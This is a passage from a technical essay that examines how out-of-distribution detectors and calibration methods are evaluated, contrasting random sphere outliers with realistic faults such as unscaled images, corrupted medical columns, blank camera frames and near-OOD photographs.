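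Recalibration had little chance of succeeding, because it adjusts the model's confidence without using the input's location. Isotonic and sigmoid regression both learn a curve from held-out ID data that maps the model's confidence to a corrected one. If the model is right on 93% of the ID inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.99, the curve lowers 0.99 to 0.93. It makes the same correction for an outlier at 5R, where the target confidence is 0.5 if there are two equally common classes.

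The study has no baseline designed for outliers. Dey and colleagues explain that ACET and two similar methods, ODIN and outlier exposure, were made for images, and that the one tabular method they found detects outliers without giving class probabilities. In response to the objection that any detector could return the class frequencies whenever it flags an input, they say this would not improve calibration on in-distribution data and would make the probabilities change abruptly, whereas a calibrated model's probabilities change gradually.

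The reply is fair, but isotonic regression calibrated in-distribution inputs about as well as the kernel methods did. Combined with the norm rule suggested earlier, it would have been well calibrated on in-distribution data and throughout the sweep, though with slightly lower accuracy.

In the 2022 version, the kernel methods chose the nearest cell by Euclidean distance and weren't compared with recalibrated methods. They still improved OOD calibration by a large margin, so the gain on tabular data doesn't depend on the geodesic distance that the final version introduced. On ID data, the kernel forest was much better calibrated than the random forest, but the kernel network improved on its parent network only when training data was plentiful.

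### What the summaries hide

The summary curves show the median over the 45 datasets, with a band for the middle half. At any radius, about eleven datasets lie below the band and eleven above it, so a method could fail on a fifth of the datasets without the summary showing it. The appendix plots error and mean maximum confidence separately for each dataset, so it is the best place to start when choosing a method for a particular kind of table.

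Averaging over radii would hide even more. Here are two invented detectors and their OOD calibration errors:

| Radius | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2R | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 3R | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 4R | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 5R | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A kernel method with wide Gaussians might be overconfident at the edge of the data and perfect beyond it, while a ReLU network might pass at radius R and get steadily worse farther out. Dey and colleagues plot the error against distance, so a reader could tell these two detectors apart from the figures, but not from the verbal summary, which covers all the radii at once.

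The difference between R and 2R could matter for their own method. The constant added in the final version, b/log(n) with b almost exactly 1, looked too large for wide tables in their original units. It is more plausible here, because dividing by the largest norm makes the Gaussians narrower and their peaks much higher. Suppose there are 10,000 standard normal inputs in 100 dimensions, rescaled so that R is 1, and a cell whose Gaussian is as wide as the data. The constant exceeds the Gaussian beyond a distance of about 1.4 from the cell's centre. If that centre is near the origin, the model is still confident at R, but its predictions have reverted to the class frequencies by 2R. If the Gaussian is half as wide, the distance is about 0.85, so the predictions have already reverted at R and the model passes there too.

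The 2022 version gives a very different constant, b = exp(−10^√d). For 100 columns that is exp(−10¹⁰), and an outlier would have to be about 141,000 widths from a cell's centre before the constant dominated. Even with widths of 0.001, that distance is 141 times the largest training norm, and the sweep ends at 5 times that norm. The good results on wide tables in 2022 are hard to reconcile with this formula, so the code probably computed something else.

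### Simulations, and a sphere of radius 20

Simulated data have the advantage that the true class probabilities are known. Dey and colleagues drew 10,000 training points in two dimensions from patterns such as spirals, concentric circles and sine waves, with two equally common classes. The kernel methods' mean maximum confidence fell towards 0.5 as the distance from the origin grew, while the parent models stayed overconfident. (Anyone repeating the "Gaussian XOR" simulation should know that the paper prints the same two centres for both classes, which would make them impossible to tell apart. One class presumably has its centres on the other diagonal.)

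The experiments in higher dimensions used an example that Gerard Trunk published in 1979. Its two classes are Gaussians with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in every coordinate. The i-th coordinate of μ is 1/√i, so each new coordinate carries less information than the one before. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 15.9% with one coordinate, 4.4% with ten and 1.1% with a hundred.

This is the simulation mentioned earlier, with the radius fixed at 20. In the original units, a typical training input has a norm of 20 at about 390 columns. With more columns, the "outliers" would lie closer to the origin than the data.

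They report that the kernel methods worked better in high dimensions with geodesic distance, and they used only that version from then on. The geodesic and Euclidean versions differ only in how they choose the cell for a new input. The 2022 paper had already noted that Euclidean distance could pick the wrong cell when cells are large, reducing accuracy somewhat. High dimensions make this worse because the distances become so similar. With 100 columns, an outlier at radius 20 is 22.4 ± 0.9 from cell centres that have a norm of 10, so the nearest centre may be nearest by chance.

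On the outliers, however, the choice of cell should hardly matter. At a distance of 22, a Gaussian of width 1 is negligible beside a constant of 0.1, so both versions should return 0.5 for any cell. Either geodesic distance helped mainly on ID inputs, or the code used a much smaller constant than the paper gives.

The Trunk example also shows that the OOD calibration error's target confidence of 0.5 makes sense only if a point far from the data probably belongs to neither class. By Bayes' rule, the exact log-odds between the two classes at a point x are 2μ·x. For random points on the sphere of radius 20, this gives an average confidence of 0.99 with two columns and 0.94 with a hundred. A model that had learned both class distributions perfectly and applied Bayes' rule would therefore have an OOD calibration error of at least 0.44. The assumption that such a point probably belongs to neither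 class is usually sensible for a bad sensor reading, but a classifier could not learn it from the data.

### Images that nobody rescaled

Charpentier and colleagues tested Posterior Network and its competitors on what they call out-of-domain (OODom) data. They trained the models on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, then tested them on images from a different dataset with pixel values left between 0 and 255. This reproduces the forgotten division by 255 from the first section, but on images that were already OOD.

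The test points lie much further out than any in Dey and colleagues' sweep. A photograph whose norm is 27.7 after rescaling has a norm of about 7,060 without it, around 140 times the R of 49.9 used earlier. The points also lie in different directions, because they are real images with no negative coordinates.

The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. Unlike the AUROC, this area depends on the percentage of test inputs that are ID, and random scores give an area equal to that percentage. If there are r outliers per ID input and the detector ranks every outlier as more normal than every ID input, the area is about 100 · (1 − r·ln(1 + 1/r)).

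The table uses the highest class probability as the score. The in-distribution data are MNIST digits in the first two columns and CIFAR-10 photographs in the last two. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The last two rows assume that 14,000 digits are compared with 70,000 characters, and 12,000 photographs with the 26,032 house numbers in the standard SVHN test set.

| Method | KMNIST, rescaled | KMNIST, not rescaled | SVHN, rescaled | SVHN, not rescaled |
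|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 94.0 | 31.6 | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| Ensemble | 97.1 | 41.7 | 77.8 | 63.2 |
| Distribution distillation | 96.6 | 11.5 | 75.6 | 17.8 |
| Prior Network | 93.0 | 9.5 | 59.3 | 17.8 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 60.8 | 9.4 | 67.1 | 17.8 |
| Posterior Network | 95.8 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 100.0 |
| Random scores | 16.7 | 16.7 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Worst possible ranking | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

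Distribution distillation, which trains one network to imitate an ensemble, scored 17.76 on the unscaled house-number images, the same score as the worst possible ranking. It must therefore have rated nearly every one of these images as more normal than every CIFAR-10 photograph, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0. A range check would have caught any image containing a pixel value of 2 or more.

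The Prior Networks failed even though they had trained on outliers. They are trained to output strong evidence for ID inputs and none for outliers, and Charpentier and colleagues used uniform noise from the valid pixel range as the training outliers. Training on this box noise did not prevent the failure at 140 radii.

Real images were a better source of training outliers, but only for detecting images of the same kind. A reverse-KL Prior Network trained with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as its outliers scored 89.0 on clothing and 9.2 on Japanese characters, both without rescaling. It had apparently learned to give uncertain predictions along the rays through clothing pictures, even for pictures 255 times as bright. Along other rays it was as overconfident as before.

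Results for ensembles depended on the architecture. An ensemble of small convolutional networks scored 63.2 on the unscaled house numbers, or 90.0 when it used the disagreement between its members to detect outliers. With VGG16, a larger network, and CIFAR-10's usual training and test split, the figures were 21.1 and 24.4, both below the 27.8 that random scores would give. This fits the theory in the previous section, in which each member of an ensemble becomes certain far from the data but the members need not agree.

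Dropout with VGG16 scored 51.39 on rescaled house numbers and 51.38 on the others, which looks like an artefact because the two sets differ by a factor of 255. The network used batch normalisation, which in training mode rescales each batch of inputs by the batch's own mean and spread. Programmers often leave a dropout network in training mode at test time to keep the dropout active. If that happened here, the first batch normalisation layer would have cancelled the factor of 255, and the rest of the network would have received ordinary values. The norm checks recommended for clipping would not detect this, because the change happens inside the model.

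Posterior Network was the best method on every unscaled test, but its perfect scores also depended on the encoder. With VGG16, it scored 91.4, and 87.7 on the usual split. Its total pseudo-count, which measures how much evidence there is for any class, scored higher, at 99.3 and 92.1 respectively.

### Are tables harder than images?

Charpentier and colleagues have only indirect evidence for their remark that tabular data were harder for the competing methods, because they ran no unscaled tests on tables. Their tabular outliers were whole classes removed from the training data. They removed two of the eleven classes from Sensorless Drive, a table of motor current measurements with 49 columns, and the class "sky" from Segment, which has 18 columns describing patches of outdoor images.

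| Method | Sensorless Drive | Segment |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 35.4 | 41.5 |
| Ensemble | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 45.9 | 75.5 |
| Posterior Network | 72.9 | 98.3 |
| Random scores | about 47 | about 55 |

The random scores are valid only if all the inputs from the removed classes served as outliers. If they did, the ensembles were close to guessing on both tables, although the same method scored 97.1 on Japanese characters. But a removed motor fault resembles the remaining faults much more than a Japanese character resembles a digit, so these results can't show whether the gap comes from the type of data, the difficulty of the outliers, or both. The remark may still be right, and values outside the training range may be part of the reason.

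### Multiplying one medical measurement

*Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) multiplies one randomly chosen column by 10 or 1,000 for every patient in the test set to simulate faulty sensors, software bugs and typing errors.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, extended the experiment to factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, repeating it with 100 different columns for each factor and model. They computed an AUROC from the model's uncertainty on the corrupted and the original records, including records from the eICU hospital database. In most models, the AUROC fell as the factor grew, to values much worse than guessing, whichever measure of uncertainty they used. It should have risen, because larger factors make the corrupted values more implausible.

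These records can be compared with sphere outliers. The table assumes 100 independent standard normal columns, 10,000 training rows and multiplication after standardising.

| Factor | Median norm of a corrupted row | Rows whose altered value is still within 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94R | 24% |
| 100 | 5.3R | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 53R | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 530R | 0.024% |

With a factor of 10, most corrupted rows are still inside the sphere and about a quarter look normal, so no detector could reach an AUROC of 1. A factor of 100 puts rows about as far out as the end of Dey and colleagues' sweep, and the two larger factors put them far beyond it.

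Multiplying a value before standardising it can give a very different result from multiplying it afterwards. Suppose body temperature has a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.7. Multiplying a reading of 37 by 10 before standardising puts it 476 standard deviations above the mean, while multiplying after standardising leaves it at 0, which is the mean. Columns of zeros and ones have a similar problem in their original units, because a zero stays zero whatever the factor.

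An AUROC averaged over columns doesn't show how the failures are spread among them, which would matter to a hospital. If a column has no effect on a model's output, corrupting it gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the output depends on the column and corrupting it makes the prediction highly confident, the AUROC may be close to 0. An average of 0.2 could therefore come from 40 columns with no effect and 60 with an AUROC near 0, or from 100 columns that all score about 0.2. In the first case, the hospital could put range limits on those 60 columns.

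A corrupted row and a sphere outlier at the same distance also differ in how many of their columns are abnormal. At 5.3R in 100 dimensions, the sphere outlier's coordinates have a standard deviation of about 6.8, so most of them are outside the normal range. The corrupted row has 99 ordinary columns and one value that is typically about 67 standard deviations from the mean. A model that mishandles only one column could do well on sphere outliers, because it can detect them from the other 99. It could still give a confident prediction for a patient whose temperature someone typed without the decimal point.

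## What a pass or a failure says about real inputs

A detector can get a perfect result on the sphere and still be guessing on every image a camera can produce. Suppose a tester adds a range check, which rejects inputs with invalid pixel values, to a detector that scores inputs at random. If the ID data are photographs, the check rejects every sphere outlier, so the combined detector has an AUROC of 1 on the sphere. On outliers with valid pixel values, only the random scores count, and the AUROC is 0.5.

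If the detector rejects all 1,000 sphere outliers, the tester can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.3% of the points on that sphere. This claim covers only new random draws from the same sphere. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) make the general point that a low error on one distribution is not, by itself, an estimate of the error on another.

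Results look too good when the same outliers are used for both tuning and testing, so Shafaei and colleagues' benchmark, OD-test, uses three datasets in each trial: one of ID inputs, one of outliers for choosing the detector's settings, and one of different outliers for the final test. Sphere outliers would make a poor tuning set. For the colour images used earlier, with R = 49.9, they could lead a tester to choose a norm threshold at R, which separates them perfectly from the ID data. Box noise has a norm of about 32, so that threshold would accept all of it as ID. In the 2018 OD-test results, the accuracy of existing detectors fell towards guessing as the images became larger and more realistic.

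### What a failure reveals

A detector that fails on the sphere has accepted points that a one-line range check would reject, so its score does not rise reliably with distance from the data. How much this matters depends on which inputs can reach the model. A hospital's table can contain almost any number, whereas a photo service that clips pixel values will never send the model a sphere outlier. Adding a range check before the detector is an easy fix in both cases, but the detector still uses the faulty score for inputs inside the range.

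The closest evidence, which comes from blank images, doesn't support the inference that a detector that accepts outliers drawn from a sphere must also do badly on unfamiliar photographs. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduces the NINCO dataset, which has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, each checked by eye for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also supplies 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images, such as plain black frames. A detector fails a unit test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

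The blank frames have valid pixel values, so a range check cannot catch them. A norm threshold would catch the white frames but not the black ones, whose norm is 0. Real cameras can produce blank frames when they are covered or broken.

The table shows the percentage of frames accepted with two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt), both pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance and ViM use the classifier's internal features. ViM combines the classifier's output with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features.

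| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Highest class probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT | Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt | Highest class probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance accepts every black, white and grey frame, yet it is one of the better detectors on the NINCO photographs. Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 models that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried. Discarding every detector that fails on blank frames would therefore remove some of the best detectors of unfamiliar animals. Conversely, detectors that use CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) without further training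 do well on the unit tests but are not competitive with the best detectors on the photographs.

The ViT with Mahalanobis distance rejected every frame in the table and had the lowest average error on NINCO. It still accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which are easy to confuse with ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance accepts under 3% of the monochrome frames, so a tester who tried only those would call it safe. But the colours it accepts include black, which a dead camera is most likely to send. Tests that sample random directions on a sphere can likewise miss the few directions in which real faults occur.

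### Better on noise, worse on photographs

Dey and colleagues tested the same networks on box noise and on real images. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on each of three image collections, trained other versions with ACET, and built a kernel density network from the transformer's features. The table gives the OOD calibration error, averaged over five runs.

| ID data | Outliers | Original network | ACET | Kernel density network |
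|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Box noise | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| SVHN | Box noise | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

On CIFAR-10, ACET almost eliminated the error on noise but slightly raised it on both sets of real outliers. On SVHN, the error on real outliers rose by more than half. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ACET did not help even on noise (0.05 before, 0.08 after), and the error on CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.23 to 0.62. Anyone who chose between the original CIFAR-10 network and the ACET version by their results on noise would pick the one that is worse calibrated on photographs.

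This evidence applies to sphere outliers only by analogy, because box noise lies inside the hypercube. ACET also trains on similar noise, so its low error on box noise is unsurprising.

A poorly calibrated network can still rank real outliers well. On the same three sets of outliers, the ACET network trained on CIFAR-10 had AUROCs of 0.99 for noise, 0.96 for CIFAR-100 and 0.98 for SVHN. Yet its calibration error of 0.90 on SVHN means that its average confidence on those house numbers was at least 0.995. The FPR95 was 5%, so if confidence was also the detection score, about 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs must have had a confidence above roughly 0.995, with nearly all the house numbers just below them. A carefully set threshold could use that gap, but a person who saw "99%" next to a house number labelled as a frog would get no warning.

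A simulation in the same paper varies visible features of images instead of distance. Dey and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish circles from rectangles in images of 100 by 100 pixels, then tested it on ellipses, blends of the two shapes, and shapes that were too bright or too dark. The network was overconfident on all of these, while the kernel density network's confidence fell as the shapes became less like the training shapes. The training shapes had a pixel value of 127 on a black background, so a complete rectangle of 20 by 50 pixels has a norm of about 4,016. An ellipse 60 pixels long and 20 wide has a norm of about 3,900, so it lies inside the sphere of radius R, and a radius sweep that started at R would never come near it.

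### Searching for the worst outlier

Random sampling can miss rare failures, so Yoon and colleagues search for them. Besides the colour changes described earlier, they use StyleGAN2, an image generator that they train on SVHN to turn a code of 64 numbers into a picture of a house number. The codes are vectors of length 1, so they also form a sphere, but every point on this sphere corresponds to a fairly plausible image. The search moves over the sphere and keeps the image that the detector scores as most normal.

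| Detector | AUROC on SVHN test images | AUROC on images found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.169 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.488 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.616 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.620 |
| ROWL | 0.997 | 0.659 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.893 |

The six detectors score almost the same on the standard test but very differently on the search, whose scores come from the worst images it could find. Someone who uses the Mahalanobis detector on ordinary house numbers should still expect results close to 0.993, unless an attacker picks the images.

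A tester could run the same kind of search over directions on the pixel sphere. This would be a much harder test than 1,000 random draws, but it would still find only points with impossible pixel values. Drawing random codes from the generator's sphere seems more useful for images, because the sampling is still simple and uniform, and the outliers have image structure. They would be limited to the kinds of picture the generator had learned.

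### Where detectors stand on near-OOD images

Sphere outliers are about as unlike photographs as a test point can be, but the errors that worry users mostly involve inputs that resemble the ID data. The table compares results on near-OOD images, which resemble the ID data, and far-OOD images in four papers from 2026. SCALE adjusts a network's activations at test time, GEN scores how widely the class probabilities are spread, and PLUS is an extra signal that *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds to existing detectors. The method in *TINS* (2026) uses CLIP. The figures from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) are averages over its near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

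| Source | ID data | Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahiaoui and colleagues | ImageNet | SCALE | 0.814 | 59.8% | 0.965 | 16.5% |
| *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* | ImageNet | GEN | 0.847 | 58.8% | 0.938 | 25.3% |
| *Don't Replace, Complement* | ImageNet | GEN with PLUS | 0.850 | 52.6% | 0.919 | 37.2% |
| *TINS* | CIFAR-100 | TINS | – | 33.4% | – | 2.9% |

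On ImageNet, these detectors still accept more than half of the near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, TINS cut the near-OOD FPR95 from an earlier method's 62.5% to 33.4%, and the far-OOD FPR95 from 20.0% to 2.9%. Far-OOD detection is therefore close to solved on CIFAR-100, but TINS still accepts a third of the near-OOD images.

Some apparent failures occur because the benchmark's outlier sets contain ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets and found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets in the ImageNet rows. A detector that treated those images like any other ID input would accept 95% of them, giving it an FPR95 of about 40% even if it rejected every true outlier. Artificial outliers have an advantage here, since nobody has to check a sphere outlier for ImageNet objects.

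Outliers are still hard to detect in cleaner test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes 655 outliers from ImageNet's own validation set. The lowest FPR95 on them is 65.0% and the highest AUROC is 0.842, from two different detectors. On a popular far-OOD set of plant photographs, the paper's best results are an FPR95 of 1.2% and an AUROC of 0.998.

"Near" is a loose label, and results vary widely between datasets. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) trained a detector on some dog breeds and tested whether it could tell them from similar ones, such as golden retrievers from Labradors. It had an AUROC of 0.996 and an FPR95 of 0%. The same method, trained on eye scans graded for diabetic damage and tested on scans showing other eye diseases, had an AUROC of 0.792 and accepted 73% of the outliers. The method trains on artificial outliers placed just beyond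 the ID features, between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a Mahalanobis score, because Karzanov and Detyniecki consider more distant ones too easy for the network to learn anything useful from.

Learning theory also distinguishes distant outliers from nearby ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that an algorithm that sees only ID data can reach an arbitrarily small error if all outliers are more than some known distance τ from every possible ID input. One rule that works is to accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and it accepts nearly all ID inputs once the training set is large enough, although that may take an enormous number of examples in high dimensions.

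If all we know is that the ID and OOD regions don't overlap, no algorithm works in every case, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite training set. The favourable result covers a sphere of radius 1.5R if no ID input has a norm above R, because every outlier is then at least 0.5R from the ID data. Fur seals and sea lions may have no such gap between them, and a detector then has to rely on assumptions that the training data cannot confirm.

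### A proof that assumes the sphere

Some arguments for a detector's safety assume that outliers behave like sphere outliers. The exponential bound from *LoFT*, given earlier, requires the feature vectors of OOD inputs to be uniformly distributed on a sphere. The justification in the paper's appendix is that a uniform distribution assumes the least about unknown noise.

Suppose the features have 512 coordinates and the classifier accepts any input whose cosine with a class direction is at least 0.3, a generous threshold. The bound is then exp(−512 × 0.09/2), or about 10⁻¹⁰ per class. With 100 classes, the classifier would accept at most one outlier in a hundred million.

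The directions of real outliers are not uniformly random. A network that has learned to recognise sea lions responds to flippers, whiskers and wet fur, so the features of a fur seal point partly in the sea-lion direction. Scaled to length 1, those features are a·u + √(1 − a²)·w, where u is the unit vector in the sea-lion direction and w is a unit vector at right angles to it. The cosine with u is exactly a in any number of dimensions, so extra dimensions help only against the random part of an outlier. If a is 0.7, the classifier accepts the fur seal with 512 coordinates and would accept it with five million.

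Points drawn uniformly from a sphere in pixel space may not satisfy the premise either, because the premise is about features. A network can map inputs from every direction in pixel space to a small cluster in feature space, and that cluster may lie near a class direction.

The measured error rates in *LoFT* are far from exponentially small. When OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was fine-tuned on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on six sets of real outliers ranged from 38% to 70% and averaged 54.6%. That average is well below the 86.3% and 81.9% averages for two older methods, which supports the claim that pretrained features help. The results are not evidence for the exponential rate, although the paper presents them as validating the bound. They don't strictly refute the rate either, because the experiment used the highest class probability as its score instead of the angle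 used in the proof.

### Faults that leave the normal range

The case for the sphere test is strongest where input values are unbounded. Such inputs can contain the unit errors and sensor drift mentioned earlier, as well as missing readings, which some databases store as −999. A benchmark of photographs contains none of these faults. However, most of these faults have much more structure than a random direction, and some reduce the norm.

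If an image's pixel values are not divided by 255, its cosine similarity with other photographs is still about 0.8, so a detector may treat the image quite differently from a sphere outlier of the same norm.

A detector's design can also remove the evidence of such a fault. Yahiaoui and colleagues divide most of the feature vectors they monitor by their length, since this tends to improve distance-based detectors on ordinary images. They leave unscaled only the share of positions where each feature is active. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an image by 255 would then hardly change the monitored values, as with the direction-only scores described earlier.

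Skipping normalisation can shrink or enlarge an input's norm. Suppose an image pipeline should subtract 0.45 from each pixel and divide the result by 0.225. Correctly processed images then have a root-mean-square value of about 1. Without this step the value is about 0.5, so the images have half the usual norm and lie well inside the sphere. In tabular data, skipping normalisation usually makes the norm larger. A body temperature of 37 °C, which should become 0, stays at 37, which on the normalised scale means 37 standard deviations above the mean.

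Most sensor and typing faults, like the corrupted medical records described earlier, make one column abnormal rather than many. In 100 dimensions, the largest coordinate of a random direction typically accounts for about 8% of the squared length, whereas a value of −999 in an otherwise normal standardised row accounts for nearly all of that row's squared length. The chance that a random direction has even 90% of its squared length in a single coordinate is below 10⁻⁴⁸, so no practical number of sphere outliers will include one that resembles this fault.

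A detector can therefore pass the sphere test and still miss the most common kind of fault. Suppose a detector counts how many columns of a row are outside their training range, and the training data has 1,000 rows and 100 independent standard normal columns. About 82% of new ID rows have no column out of range and about 98% have at most one, so a threshold that accepts at least 95% of ID rows must allow one. On a sphere of radius 2R, a typical outlier has about 19 columns out of range, and the detector rejects practically all of them. If one value in a real row becomes a million, the count rises by at most one, so the detector still accepts the roughly 82% of such rows that have no other column out of range.

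The sphere test does not reveal this problem. To find it, the tester has to take real rows, replace one value at a time with increasingly extreme ones, and report the worst column. With 100 columns and both signs, this takes 200 short sweeps. Measuring how far values lie outside the range would solve the problem.

Some faults also can't be detected from an input's norm. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026), in *phepy*, provide a small test for this, which they compare to finding a needle in a haystack. The training data come from a normal distribution in ten dimensions, except that one feature always has the same value. An input is OOD if that feature has any other value, even when nothing else about it is unusual.

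Suppose one of ten features is always 0 in the training data, the other nine are standard normal, and there are 10,000 training rows. The sphere's radius R is then about 5.9, while 95% of ID rows have a norm below 4.1. A detector that rejects any row with a norm above 4.1 therefore rejects every sphere outlier. If the constant feature starts to vary like the others, the same detector accepts 92% of the resulting rows.

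Several standard detectors did badly on the needle test. A one-class support vector machine gave the same confidence whatever the value of the constant feature, and Mahalanobis distance also failed. A Gaussian process did well, and so did an autoencoder that used the Mahalanobis distance of its reconstruction errors as the score.

The failure of plain Mahalanobis distance is surprising, because dividing by a tiny variance should make any change in the constant feature stand out. A feature with zero variance makes the covariance matrix impossible to invert, and a common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, gives such a feature no weight. This is a more likely cause than the number of dimensions, which Krumbiegel and colleagues blame, because ten is not many. If so, adding a small constant to each variance would probably fix the problem.

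Training a classifier on random noise did not help either. Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the noise and the in-distribution data. Sphere outliers would avoid most of that overlap, but a classifier could separate them by length and still ignore the constant feature.

### Matching tests to risks

| Deployment risk | Test that probes it | What the sphere test adds |
|---|---|---|
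| Extreme values in many columns at once | Radius sweep around the data mean | It is the direct test |
| Wrong unit, missing-value code or broken sensor in one column | Real rows with one value replaced at a time, reported for the worst column | Very little, because random directions almost never resemble such a fault |
| Readings that are normal separately but inconsistent together | Rows with each column shuffled independently, and the needle test | Some, at radii where the individual values still look normal |
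| Missing division by 255 | Real images at the wrong scale | The right distance but the wrong direction |
| Skipped normalisation | ID inputs processed without that step | Nothing if the step increases the norm |
| Covered, broken or overexposed camera | Black, white and grey frames | Nothing |
| Unfamiliar objects that resemble known classes | Hand-checked near-OOD photographs, reported class by class | Nothing |
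| Rare or deliberately chosen variants of an outlier | Adversarial search with a generator or image transformations | Nothing from random draws |
| Settings that suit only the outliers used for tuning | Different outliers for tuning and for the final test, as in OD-test | One extra set of outliers |
| Misleading confidence shown to a user | OOD calibration error on real outliers | The same measurement for distant inputs only |
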